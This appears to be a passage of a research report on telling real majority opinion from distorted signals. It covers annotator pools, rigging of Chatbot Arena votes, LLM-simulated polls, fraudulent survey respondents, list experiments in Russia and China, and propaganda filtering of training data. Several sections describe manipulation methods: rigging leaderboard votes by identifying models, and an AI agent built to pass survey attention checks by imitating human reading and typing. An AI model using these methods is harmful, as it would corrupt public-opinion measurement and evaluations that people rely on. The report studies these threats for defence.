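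### Paid annotators

The research institute AI2 trained its Delphi model to judge whether actions are ethical, using several collections of judgements by crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. To change those judgements, a campaign would have to get its own people into the pool of workers, because publishing articles or posts wouldn't affect them. There is no sign that any campaign did this to Delphi.

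The choice of annotators can still make a benchmark misrepresent the majority view. Critics have argued that Delphi's annotators were disproportionately white and young. Panels can also be small. The commonsense benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues used about 23 raters per statement. Volunteer panels aren't random samples, but if 60% of a population hold a view, even a random panel of 23 will show a majority against it about 16% of the time.

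*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) compared Delphi with the users of ISideWith, a website that asks Americans about political issues and matches them with parties. It measured agreement as one minus the difference between the model's figure for "yes" and a group's, which equals OpinionQA's score when a question has two answers. Delphi's agreement with the site's Democrats was 0.11 higher than its agreement with users overall, and its agreement with Republicans was 0.14 lower.

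Rystrøm also tested whether Delphi was less certain about divisive questions. The study measured disagreement as 4*g*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the share of people who say yes. This measure is 1 when people are evenly split and 0.36 when they split 90/10. Delphi's uncertainty was unrelated to it, and Delphi answered most questions confidently whether or not people agreed about them.

This audit compares one unrepresentative group with another, since ISideWith's users choose to take its quiz. The difference between Democrats and Republicans is therefore more informative than the comparison with the site's average, which may be far from the national average. Delphi also estimates whether a statement is ethical, which isn't quite the same as predicting how many people would agree with it. The result is good evidence of a political skew in Delphi's answers, but weak evidence about how far they were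 from the American majority.

### Open voting between models

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of anyone who visits its website. A visitor enters a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates ratings from all the votes. If two models' ratings differ by *d* points, the higher-rated one should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

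of the votes between them. A lead of five points corresponds to 50.7% of the votes, which is close to a tie.

The site measures which answers its visitors prefer, and most of their requests are unrelated to political opinion. The votes still indicate what a majority prefers, but they are vulnerable to distortion because nobody selects the voters to represent a population.

Two studies from 2025 tested how many dishonest votes would change the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that simple software could often identify which model had written an answer, so hiding the names did not prevent people from voting for a favourite. In an offline simulation of the site, about 700 dishonest votes moved the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 did the same for the fifth-placed model.

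*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation, based on about 1.7 million real votes, in which only hundreds of rigged votes were needed to raise a model's rank. The ratings depend on one another, so the researchers could also influence the model's rank through votes between two other models.

These numbers are tiny compared with the sixth of all posts that a campaign needs in order to make a 40% minority look like half of the population. A few votes can change the order of the leaderboard because neighbouring models are often almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows the same sensitivity without any fraud. Removing just 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their effect, could change which models came top.

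The simulations show that the ranking could be manipulated, but not that anyone had done so. In January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempts, though some may have gone unnoticed. They already used bot protection and limits on how often people could vote, and were adding logins and other checks. These measures matter because a dishonest voter has to start dozens of conversations for each useful vote. Someone has claimed online to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking, but the claim is unconfirmed.

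A separate dispute is over whether the site favors some of the companies whose models it ranks. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, who concluded that a few large companies benefited unfairly from the way the site works. This could be true even if all the votes were honest. LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the researchers' conclusion in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, and that these often come from the biggest laboratories.

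### Elections and simulated citizens

Election results avoid several of these problems. Officials check who is entitled to vote and count each voter once, so posting the same message a million times adds no votes. A campaign may persuade some voters, but their votes are still genuine.

However, an election only decides who holds office. Suppose a candidate who promises a certain policy wins 52% of the vote. If 70% of that candidate's voters support the policy, along with 20% of everyone else's, only 46% of voters support it. A model trained to treat the winner's programme as the majority view would be wrong about this policy. The result also leaves out people who did not vote. If turnout is 60%, the winner has the votes of about 31% of eligible voters.

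A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to represent the population, who discuss an issue before deciding. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a simulated assembly as a standard for AI models in *Utility Engineering*. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data and had language models state each citizen's preferences. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to match the assembly's answers, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority choices on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

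The training clearly worked, but the model learned to match other models' predictions about people. The census data make the mix of ages and backgrounds realistic but contain no opinions. If propaganda had distorted how the other models portrayed a group, their simulated citizens would repeat the error, and training would pass it on to the new model.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that the training reduced the model's political bias. They measured this by comparing the model's preferences with those of politicians and parties, which they had also simulated. The result is evidence that the model moved towards the simulated centre, but it doesn't establish where the real centre is.

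### Models in place of a poll

Researchers have two main ways to use a model as a poll. They can ask it to answer as one person after another and count the answers, or ask it directly for the percentages. Gong and colleagues compared these methods on 84 policy questions for 20 groups of Americans. Asking directly gave results closer to the survey data in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and reduced the average distance from the data by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1.

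Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the better method depends on the model's training. They tested three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on Pew's questions about the economy. To simulate individuals, they had the models answer in their own words, as in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. The table shows their average errors converted to OpinionQA's score.

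| Model | Simulating individuals | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Even split across the answers | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Two of the three post-trained models did worse than an even split when they simulated individuals. Their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, and choosing words more randomly did not solve the problem. One would expect this if training on ratings rewards a model for always giving the most approved answer.

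Post-trained models also overstated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans by a factor of about two, while base models understated them by about 30%. A poll of simulated people can therefore exaggerate both how much members of each group agree and how divided the country is.

Asking Claude Opus 4.6 for percentages gave the best result. But the survey dates from 2019, so its results may have been in the model's training data. The model's estimates may be less accurate for questions that no pollster has asked, which is where a substitute for a poll would be most useful.

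MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes other work in which researchers asked models how supporters of each candidate in the 2024 US election would answer questions like those in exit polls, such as whether life would be better for the next generation. The predictions often varied widely, and GPT-4o's were skewed towards optimism for Harris supporters and pessimism for Trump supporters.

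A propaganda campaign could affect a poll of this kind through the text the models learn from or, if they can search the web, through the pages they find. It can't send fake respondents, because the poll has no respondents. None of these studies tested whether propaganda changes a model's estimate of public opinion.

### What a single majority label hides

Many tests reduce each question to the most common answer and count how often a model gives it. This treats a 51/49 split the same as a 95/5 split. Suppose people are split 55/45 and a model gives the more common answer 98% of the time. The model's most frequent answer matches the majority's, but its representativeness score is only 0.57. A model that splits its answers 50/50 scores 0.95, even though it favors neither answer.

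Respondents in the same country are often divided on a question. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GlobalOpinionQA, which takes its answers from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. This version covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries. Not every country has answers to every question, so there are 28,763 question-country pairs. In 56.8% of these pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so any single label would misdescribe at least 40% of the respondents.

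The 56.8% of pairs with no answer above the study's 60% threshold may include some in which more than half of the respondents chose the same answer, for example one with 55% support. Questions with many possible answers are also less likely to have one above 60%, even when several of the answers express similar views.

Wu and colleagues call it "majority-default collapse" when a model puts most of its probability on one answer even though people are divided. In one of their examples, the most popular answer had only 30% support, but two standard methods still concentrated probability on a single answer. On questions where one answer had more than 60% support, the methods they compared concentrated probability to about the same degree. Tests that include only questions with a clear majority would therefore miss most of the problem.

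To reduce the collapse, Wu and colleagues had a model describe several perspectives within each of many demographic groups, estimated the answers for each perspective and averaged them. This reduced the distance from the surveys by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method that also combined several viewpoints.

The estimates matched the surveys slightly better when every group counted equally than when each counted in proportion to its size, even though the method is meant to estimate the opinion of a whole population. The model probably made larger errors on the larger groups, so giving those groups less weight reduced the overall error. Equal weights don't account for how many people are in each group, so they could fail on a question that divides large groups from small ones.

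### Training that treats disagreement as noise

A similar loss of minority views can happen in post-training, when developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Some of those choices are mistakes, and developers want to remove them. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) describes a training method that does this without ratings known to be correct.

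The method assumes that some of the ratings, but fewer than half, have been reversed. During training, the model estimates the probability *p* of each rating. The method multiplies that rating's usual influence by *p*^*γ*, where *γ* is a positive number the developer chooses. If *γ* is 2, a rating with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its influence, while one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 1%. The developer can then delete the least probable ratings as likely errors.

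This is useful when a rater clicks the wrong button or prefers a plainly worse answer. Fujisawa and colleagues found many apparent errors in a widely used set of ratings from Anthropic, and models trained without those errors performed better.

But the method cannot distinguish a mistake from a sincere minority opinion. If 70% of raters prefer one kind of answer to a political question and 30% prefer another, the minority's ratings can look like reversed labels. Removing them would train the model as if the public were unanimous. This is an inference from the method's assumptions. Fujisawa and colleagues designed it for errors and did not test it on divided political opinions.

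The assumption about *ε* also limits how well the method protects against a coordinated campaign. The method may remove fake ratings if they are a small share of the total, but if they make up more than half of the ratings on a subject, the genuine ratings become the improbable ones and the method would tend to discard those instead.

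## How well surveys measure the genuine majority

Showing that an apparent majority on the web is false requires a better measurement of what people think, usually a survey. Benchmarks such as OpinionQA also depend on surveys. But software can pose as a respondent, and people who fear their government may not answer honestly.

### Random samples, volunteers and weighting

In a probability sample, researchers choose who takes part, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling explains how Pew recruits its US panel. It picks home addresses at random, invites people by post and lets them answer online or by phone. Nobody can volunteer. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people hold a view, the margin of error is about

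1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is 3.1 points for an even split among 1,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 can therefore be more accurate than the 20 million votes in Twitter's election polls. The formula covers only chance, though. It assumes that people who answer resemble people who refuse, and a larger sample doesn't make that true.

An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed themselves up, often after seeing an advert offering a reward. It costs less than one recruited at random. Pew Research Center found that more than 80% of the polls tracking measures such as presidential approval in 2019 used opt-in samples.

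Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. Suppose that half of a population is under 45, but only 300 of a poll's 1,000 respondents are. Of these 300, 210 (70%) support a policy, compared with 280 (40%) of the 700 older respondents. The raw result is 49% support. The pollster then counts each younger respondent as 1.67 people (500/300) and each older one as 0.71 (500/700). This raises support to 55%, a majority.

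Weighting works if the younger people in the poll think like the younger people outside it. Suppose that 100 of the 300 younger respondents are fakes who claimed to be young and said yes to everything. Only 110 of the 200 real ones (55%) support the policy, so support in the population is 47.5%. Weighting can't reveal the fakes, because it relies on what respondents report about themselves. Here it makes the error worse by raising the fakes' share of the result from 10% to almost 17%.

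### Bogus respondents

Pollsters call people "bogus respondents" if they make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. About 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources were bogus, and they tended to choose positive answers. By the earlier limits for contaminated data, a view would need 53.5% support in a poll with 7% bogus respondents before it was certain that most genuine respondents held it.

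The errors are much larger for young people and rare opinions. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question and got 3% (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Common opinions were affected too, with 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll saying abortion should be always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

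Bogus respondents can also create a false trend. In April 2025 the Bible Society published a report, based on YouGov's opt-in polls, that put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12%, up from 8% in 2018. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared this with a random-sample survey of Britain, in which churchgoing had fallen from 12% to 9%. YouGov then re-analysed its data and found fraudulent responses, and the Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly. The survey also had quotas for young people by ethnicity, and fake responses have more influence in groups with few genuine respondents. By the time the report was withdrawn, the claim of a revival had spread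 widely online. Newspapers were still citing it in January 2026, and a political scientist's rebuttal had drawn no media coverage in its first three weeks.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans that Pew ran just after the 2024 presidential election. The first used trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). The second used a commercial prescreening service that checked answers and devices. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

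| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Effect of answer order on an immigration question | 9 points | 4 points | 5 points | 14 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Matching survey respondents to the voter file made the data worse because it removed everyone who wouldn't give a name and address, most of whom were genuine.

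Trump won by about 2 points, so the unscreened survey came closest, but it did so because two errors nearly cancelled out. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study, bogus respondents had claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, and Mercer thinks many name whoever won. If so, they would tend to inflate a majority that is already well known.

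### AI agents that take surveys

Trap questions catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test whether it could get past them. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it received the age, education, income and other details of an invented person, and kept a record of its answers to keep them consistent. It imitated human reading times and typed one key at a time, with occasional mistakes. In 6,000 attempts at 20 attention checks, it made ten errors. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution, and the agent declined 97.7% of them.

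A single added instruction biased the agent's answers. It named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time by default, but only 12% after Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China. When Westwood told it to favour one party, the agent still reported its assigned party accurately, so a pollster checking the sample's party balance would have missed the bias.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. If a candidate leads by a share *L* of *n* respondents, *Ln* fake answers for the opponent produce a tie. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 answers, which is well within the margin of error, so the poll could not show who was ahead even without fake answers.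 Reversing a 60–40 majority in the same poll would take more than 320 fake answers, or a sixth of the enlarged sample.

Westwood estimates that 55 to 97 fake responses would push the false lead outside the margin of error. This estimate appears to use the margin for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide, so a statistically clear false lead would require more fake responses.

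Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than lasting in a commercial panel, where an agent needs a credible account history and must pass checks on its device and behaviour. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply, and two of them have ties to the survey company Prolific, but their distinction between completing one survey and lasting in a panel is a good one. Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be sampled, and that polls using random addresses or phone numbers are probably immune.

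In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed any of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which also supplied the raters for the commonsense benchmark described earlier. Some failures may come from people at home who paste text or look things up, so these are not exact counts of AI agents.

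Agents that used an improved version of Westwood's prompt without human help were detected every time. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that escaped detection, although it did not attempt one of the five tests. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, for a reward of $1. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) had reported that Westwood's fake answers cost five cents each. As Zhang and colleagues argue, the higher cost would deter anyone who wants the reward, but it would hardly deter a propagandist, who could buy 52 answers for about $324. Learning the tests and getting enough accounts into the right poll would be harder.

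Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* reports a lower estimate from a study that Prolific funded. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned bots rather than language models. Westwood notes that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't shared its detector. But both studies found that the problem varies greatly between platforms and is worst on Mechanical Turk.

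People can also use AI for part of a survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some apparent bots are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how people who take surveys for money, often from other countries, trade Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Interviewing a fresh random sample face to face avoids nearly all of these problems, as *Public opinion trends in American society* points out about two long-running US surveys.

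### Fear of answering honestly

Interviewing real people doesn't help if they are afraid to tell the truth. A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers split a sample at random into two groups. People in the first group see three politicians' names and say how many they support, but not which ones. People in the second group see the same names plus Vladimir Putin's. In a Russian experiment in January 2015, the average answers were 1.11 and 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly.

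*Is Putin's popularity real*, which reported the 2015 experiments, concluded that his approval ratings were largely sincere. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* and found much larger gaps between stated and estimated approval. They also ran placebo tests with the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians presumably have no reason to fear criticising.

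| | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

Castro's support fell almost as much as Putin's, so the method itself seems to understate support. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation. *Is Putin's popularity real* (2016) gives a simple model of it. Suppose people sometimes fail to count a politician they support, and this lowers the average count by *p* for each name on the list. The average is then 3*p* too low for the list of three names and 4*p* too low for the list of four. The difference between the two averages is the estimate of support, so the estimate is *p* too low.

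Adding Castro's gap to Putin's list estimates gives 62% to 66% for March 2021, almost exactly the direct result, and 77% for June 2022. A different kind of list in June 2022 gave Putin 55%, but it understated Castro's support by 31 points, so the same correction gives 86%. Each list estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the correction assumes that the lists understate support for both men equally. Frye and colleagues consider it more plausible that Putin is about as popular as polls suggest, but they do not rule out that some respondents hide their views.

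In *Solid support or secret dissent*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) used an online list experiment to ask 3,000 Russians about the war in Ukraine itself. They found high support for the war, but concluded in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* that a significant percentage of people were probably hiding their views. The face-to-face placebo tests can't correct this online result, because Frye and colleagues cite an online experiment in which the error was in the opposite direction.

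A list experiment also cannot correct for people who refuse to be interviewed. In the surveys by Frye and colleagues, 54% of the people approached cooperated in June 2021 and 43% in June 2022. Of every 100 people approached, about 37 said they supported Putin in 2021 and 36 in 2022, while the number who took part but did not express support fell from 17 to 7. In principle, Putin's 15-point rise among respondents could therefore have come entirely from opponents who stopped answering. That is an extreme assumption, and cooperation was almost as low in November 2020 (45%), when only 63% of respondents expressed support. But because it is possible, a list experiment alone cannot confirm a high approval rating in wartime.

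The best-known evidence on China comes from Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024), who found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They treat the list-experiment figures as an upper limit on support, since some people may not trust even a list. The Russian placebo tests suggest the opposite, that list experiments understate support. If they did so in China by 14 to 31 points, as in Russia in 2022, that could explain the whole gap for the 70% estimate, but only part of it for the 50% estimate. Some Chinese respondents probably do conceal opposition, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how many.

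### When propaganda has persuaded people

Propaganda can also change what people sincerely believe. In framing experiments within four Russian surveys, information about Putin's popularity affected how many people supported him, and list experiments indicated that the changes were sincere. An exaggerated majority can therefore help create a real one, in which case even a perfect survey's results would match the propaganda.

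That majority is still genuine by the definition used here, which ignores where people's opinions came from. The best argument for this definition is that nobody can be trusted to decide which opinions to leave out. Everyone gets opinions partly from parents, schools and newspapers. If analysts could discard opinions with a suspect origin, their own politics would influence which view was counted as the majority.

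The political scientist James Fishkin argues for a more demanding standard. In his deliberative polls, a random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The case for deliberative polling is strongest where a government censors its critics. People who have never heard the critics' views haven't really chosen the government's, so their agreement gives it little of the legitimacy that Gabriel attributes to majority rule. But participants who have spent a weekend studying a subject no longer resemble the public, and the organisers decide what counts as balanced. A deliberative poll estimates what people would think under better conditions, so it can't show whether web text misrepresents what they think now.

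Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people may have no settled opinion for surveys to measure. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions many people changed sides, and answers given two years apart were about as weakly correlated as answers given four years apart. If people had gradually changed their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over four years. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered almost at random.

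Random answers don't necessarily hide the majority. Suppose that 20% of people have real opinions, which split 70–30, and the other 80% answer at random and split evenly. The poll shows the correct majority, but by a much narrower margin, 54–46. If the question's wording shifts the random answers to 45–55, the poll shows a tie. Later researchers, including Christopher Achen, replied that vague questions can make stable opinions look random, and that combining several questions on one subject gives much steadier results. This reply is convincing for broad, familiar issues, though Converse's doubt is still reasonable for technical ones such as net neutrality.

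The right standard for judging web text is the opinions people actually hold, because the claim being tested is about what people think. Fishkin's standard matters more to a developer deciding whether an AI system should follow a majority at all.

### Which comparisons are sound

A survey can show that a web majority is false if it covers the same population and question at about the same time, and if the difference is larger than the survey's likely error. The comparison with Twitter's 2020 election polls passes this test, since the gap was 16 points. The net neutrality comparison supports a conclusion about which side had the majority, but not about the exact size of the distortion, because only the survey respondents had been briefed.

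Random-sample surveys are the safest standard in countries where people can criticise the government without fear. Pew Research Center accepts that opt-in polls may give similar results for all adults on a question such as presidential approval, so opt-in polls are adequate for detecting a large distortion in web text on a familiar subject. They are a poor standard for young adults, small minorities and rare beliefs, where they may contain more fake opinion than the web does.

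Surveys in repressive countries can still be useful on subjects that carry no political risk. A conclusion about support for the government is safer if the direct question and the list experiment show the same majority. Both showed majority support for Putin in June 2022, at least among people who agreed to an interview, but only the direct question did in March 2021. In China, support for the Communist Party could be anywhere from about half of the population to more than 90%. That range is too wide to determine whether chatbots' answers in Chinese, which are more favourable than their answers in English, are also closer to Chinese opinion.

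## Ways to correct or replace a distorted majority signal

Russian web text is a poor guide to what Russians think about the war in Ukraine, because publicly opposing the war is a crime in Russia. The Latvian company Tilde tried to correct for this by deleting some of that text before training a 30-billion-parameter language model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), who describe the model in *TildeOpen LLM*, believe nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

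The developers first removed pages in every language from blacklisted websites, including outlets banned under EU law and the Pravda network. They then filtered only the Russian documents a second time, using software to sort the remaining ones into 200 groups by which words tended to appear together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

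One argument is that Russian text on subjects such as the war is one-sided because the law suppresses other views, not because Russians agree. People who oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison. Checking whether the law punishes other views is a better test for distorted text than a developer's opinion of each page, because anyone can look up the law.

The filter reduces the amount of state-approved text, but it can't supply what people were afraid to write. It also deletes by subject, so an exile's article against the war may disappear along with the propaganda. If it removes the same fraction of pro-war and anti-war pages, the balance among the remaining Russian pages stays the same. Most of the model's training data about the war then comes from pages in other languages. That may make its answers about the war more accurate, but it will have less information about what Russians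 think.

Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural detail from sources such as forums, where ordinary people talk to one another. They did not test the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for many of its languages, and they could not afford to train comparison models. So nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers, and the developers warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

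The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda. The developers call the removal of banned outlets a legal obligation, but they designed the Russian subject filter themselves. They justify treating Russian differently by saying that people writing in the other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. One of those languages is Hungarian, and in 2021 Hungary passed a law restricting content about homosexuality for under-18s. That law is far milder than Russia's, but deciding how much suppression justifies a filter is still a political judgement. A government could also use the same method against its critics by blacklisting their sites. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may see even attempts at neutrality as censorship.

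Blacklists also miss text that has spread beyond its original publisher, including most of the official wording that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web pages.

### Counting sources instead of copies

Developers can limit how much repetition counts without judging what a page claims. TildeOpen's developers marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. Changing every ninth word is enough to evade this rule, because it alters 56% of the sequences.

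The developers did not apply the rule to English, because there was too much text, and they checked French and German only within each source. Some repetition survived elsewhere too. One medical text appeared three times in the Estonian data and again in translations into other languages.

Grouping pages by common origin could catch reworded and translated copies. Most Pravda sites share one central address, so a developer could count them as one source. Tracing a story that unrelated websites copied from a news agency would be much harder. Schuster and colleagues also reduced models' sensitivity to repetition by fine-tuning them, but their experiments used tables in a prompt and don't show whether grouping would work on a whole training corpus.

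Grouping sources by owner can also be misleading. A forum with a million users has one owner, and treating it as one source would give all its users together the same weight as the Pravda network. The software would have to distinguish companies that write their own pages from those that host other people's writing.

Both methods can discard posts from real people who share a slogan. Suppose 600 of 1,000 posts support a policy, 300 of them in identical words, and the 400 opposing posts are all different. Support is 60% if every post is counted, but 43% (301 of 701) if the slogan is counted once. The slogan may have come from 300 people or from one person with 300 accounts, so the posts do not show which side has more supporters. An analyst could report the whole range, or contact a sample of the senders to narrow it, as Startup Policy Lab did with the net neutrality comments.

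### Training models on surveys

Even perfectly cleaned text says nothing about people who never post. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, therefore trained models on survey results. They took 3,229 questions from Pew's American panel and taught four open models to predict how each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or Democrats, had answered. For each question and group, the penalty was

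Σ *P*(*a*) log[*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)],

where *P*(*a*) is the share of the group that chose answer *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the probability the model gave it. As in pretraining, the penalty is lowest when the two match. But here the frequencies are estimates of how many people hold a view, not counts of how often words appear.

The researchers then tested the models on about 500 questions from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the largest model's average Wasserstein distance from the survey answers (0 is a perfect match).

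| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed 40% to 50% of the gap between the prompted model and real respondents. The researchers report that distance on OpinionQA fell by 32% to 46% across all four models, though a calculation from their published averages gives 32% to 40%. A smaller model also improved for groups missing from its training data, including every age group.

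This is good evidence that survey data can correct some of a model's errors about American opinion. The researchers did not test whether the training overcomes propaganda the model has already learned, or whether it changes what a chatbot says in conversation. They used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have less to gain. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.6 came about as close to the survey answers on a different set of Pew questions. Survey data also go out of date, and training on them carries over any errors in the survey, such as those from bogus respondents. Suh and colleagues recommend using their models to help design surveys, not to replace the people who answer them.

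A model trained this way can estimate how many people hold a view without adopting it. Developers who want an accurate account of public opinion therefore don't have to treat the majority as a moral authority.

### Verifying participants

Online votes and comments would be better evidence of opinion if each person counted once. Computer scientists call a fake or duplicate identity a Sybil. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) examines how a community could vote safely when it can't remove every Sybil. It proposes requiring more than a simple majority for any change to the status quo.

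If a share *σ* of the votes are fake, a proposed change needs more than (1 + *σ*)/2 of all votes to guarantee that most real voters support it. With 20% fake votes, that is 60%. Horowitz and Manski's limits for contaminated data give the same threshold.

The drawback is that fake voters can block a change more easily. If the fake 20% all oppose it, more than 75% of genuine voters must be in favour. Once a third of the votes are fake, a change can fail even if every genuine voter supports it. People who want change can reasonably object that the rule favours existing arrangements. The researchers reply that some default is necessary. They cite an earlier result that, without a default, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to create fake voters is to accept a unanimous choice and otherwise pick a winner at random.

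The rule also depends on a good estimate of *σ*, and the researchers suggest inspecting a random sample of voters to get one. If inspectors found 10% fakes when the true figure was 30%, they would set the threshold at 55%, and the fakes would need the support of only 36% of genuine voters to pass it. An error this large is possible, given how often bot detectors misjudge accounts. The basic rule also assumes that every genuine member votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* (Meir, Talmon and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding virtual votes for the status quo.

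Personhood credentials would tackle the problem earlier, by making fake identities hard to obtain. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted issuer, such as a tax authority, give each real person at most one digital credential. When someone joins a website, the credential creates a pseudonym for that site alone. The site can detect if someone tries to register twice with the same credential. But neither the site nor the issuer can use it to identify the person or link the person's accounts on different sites, even if the site and issuer work together.

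A limit of one comment per credential would have stopped the Californian teenager who submitted millions of comments on net neutrality, but not the government employees in Zhanggong, who were real people and could have obtained credentials. A person could also lend their credential to a campaign or let an AI agent post with it. Even if a website verifies all its members, they may not be representative of the public.

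Adler and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of credentials. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on such documents would exclude them at first. That could change which side appears to have a majority. Suppose 10% of a population can't get a credential, and 80% of them support a policy, compared with 48% of everyone else. Support is then 51% overall but 48% among credential holders.

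Credentials may also discourage dissent. People may fear that a government can trace what they write, even if the cryptography prevents it. Websites could still identify them by other means. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, whose unverified posts would then be easier to dismiss. A dishonest issuer could create extra credentials for its own use. These risks are greatest in countries where censorship already distorts online opinion the most. The paper proposes credentials but does not measure how much they would improve the record of public opinion.

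### Disclosure of training data

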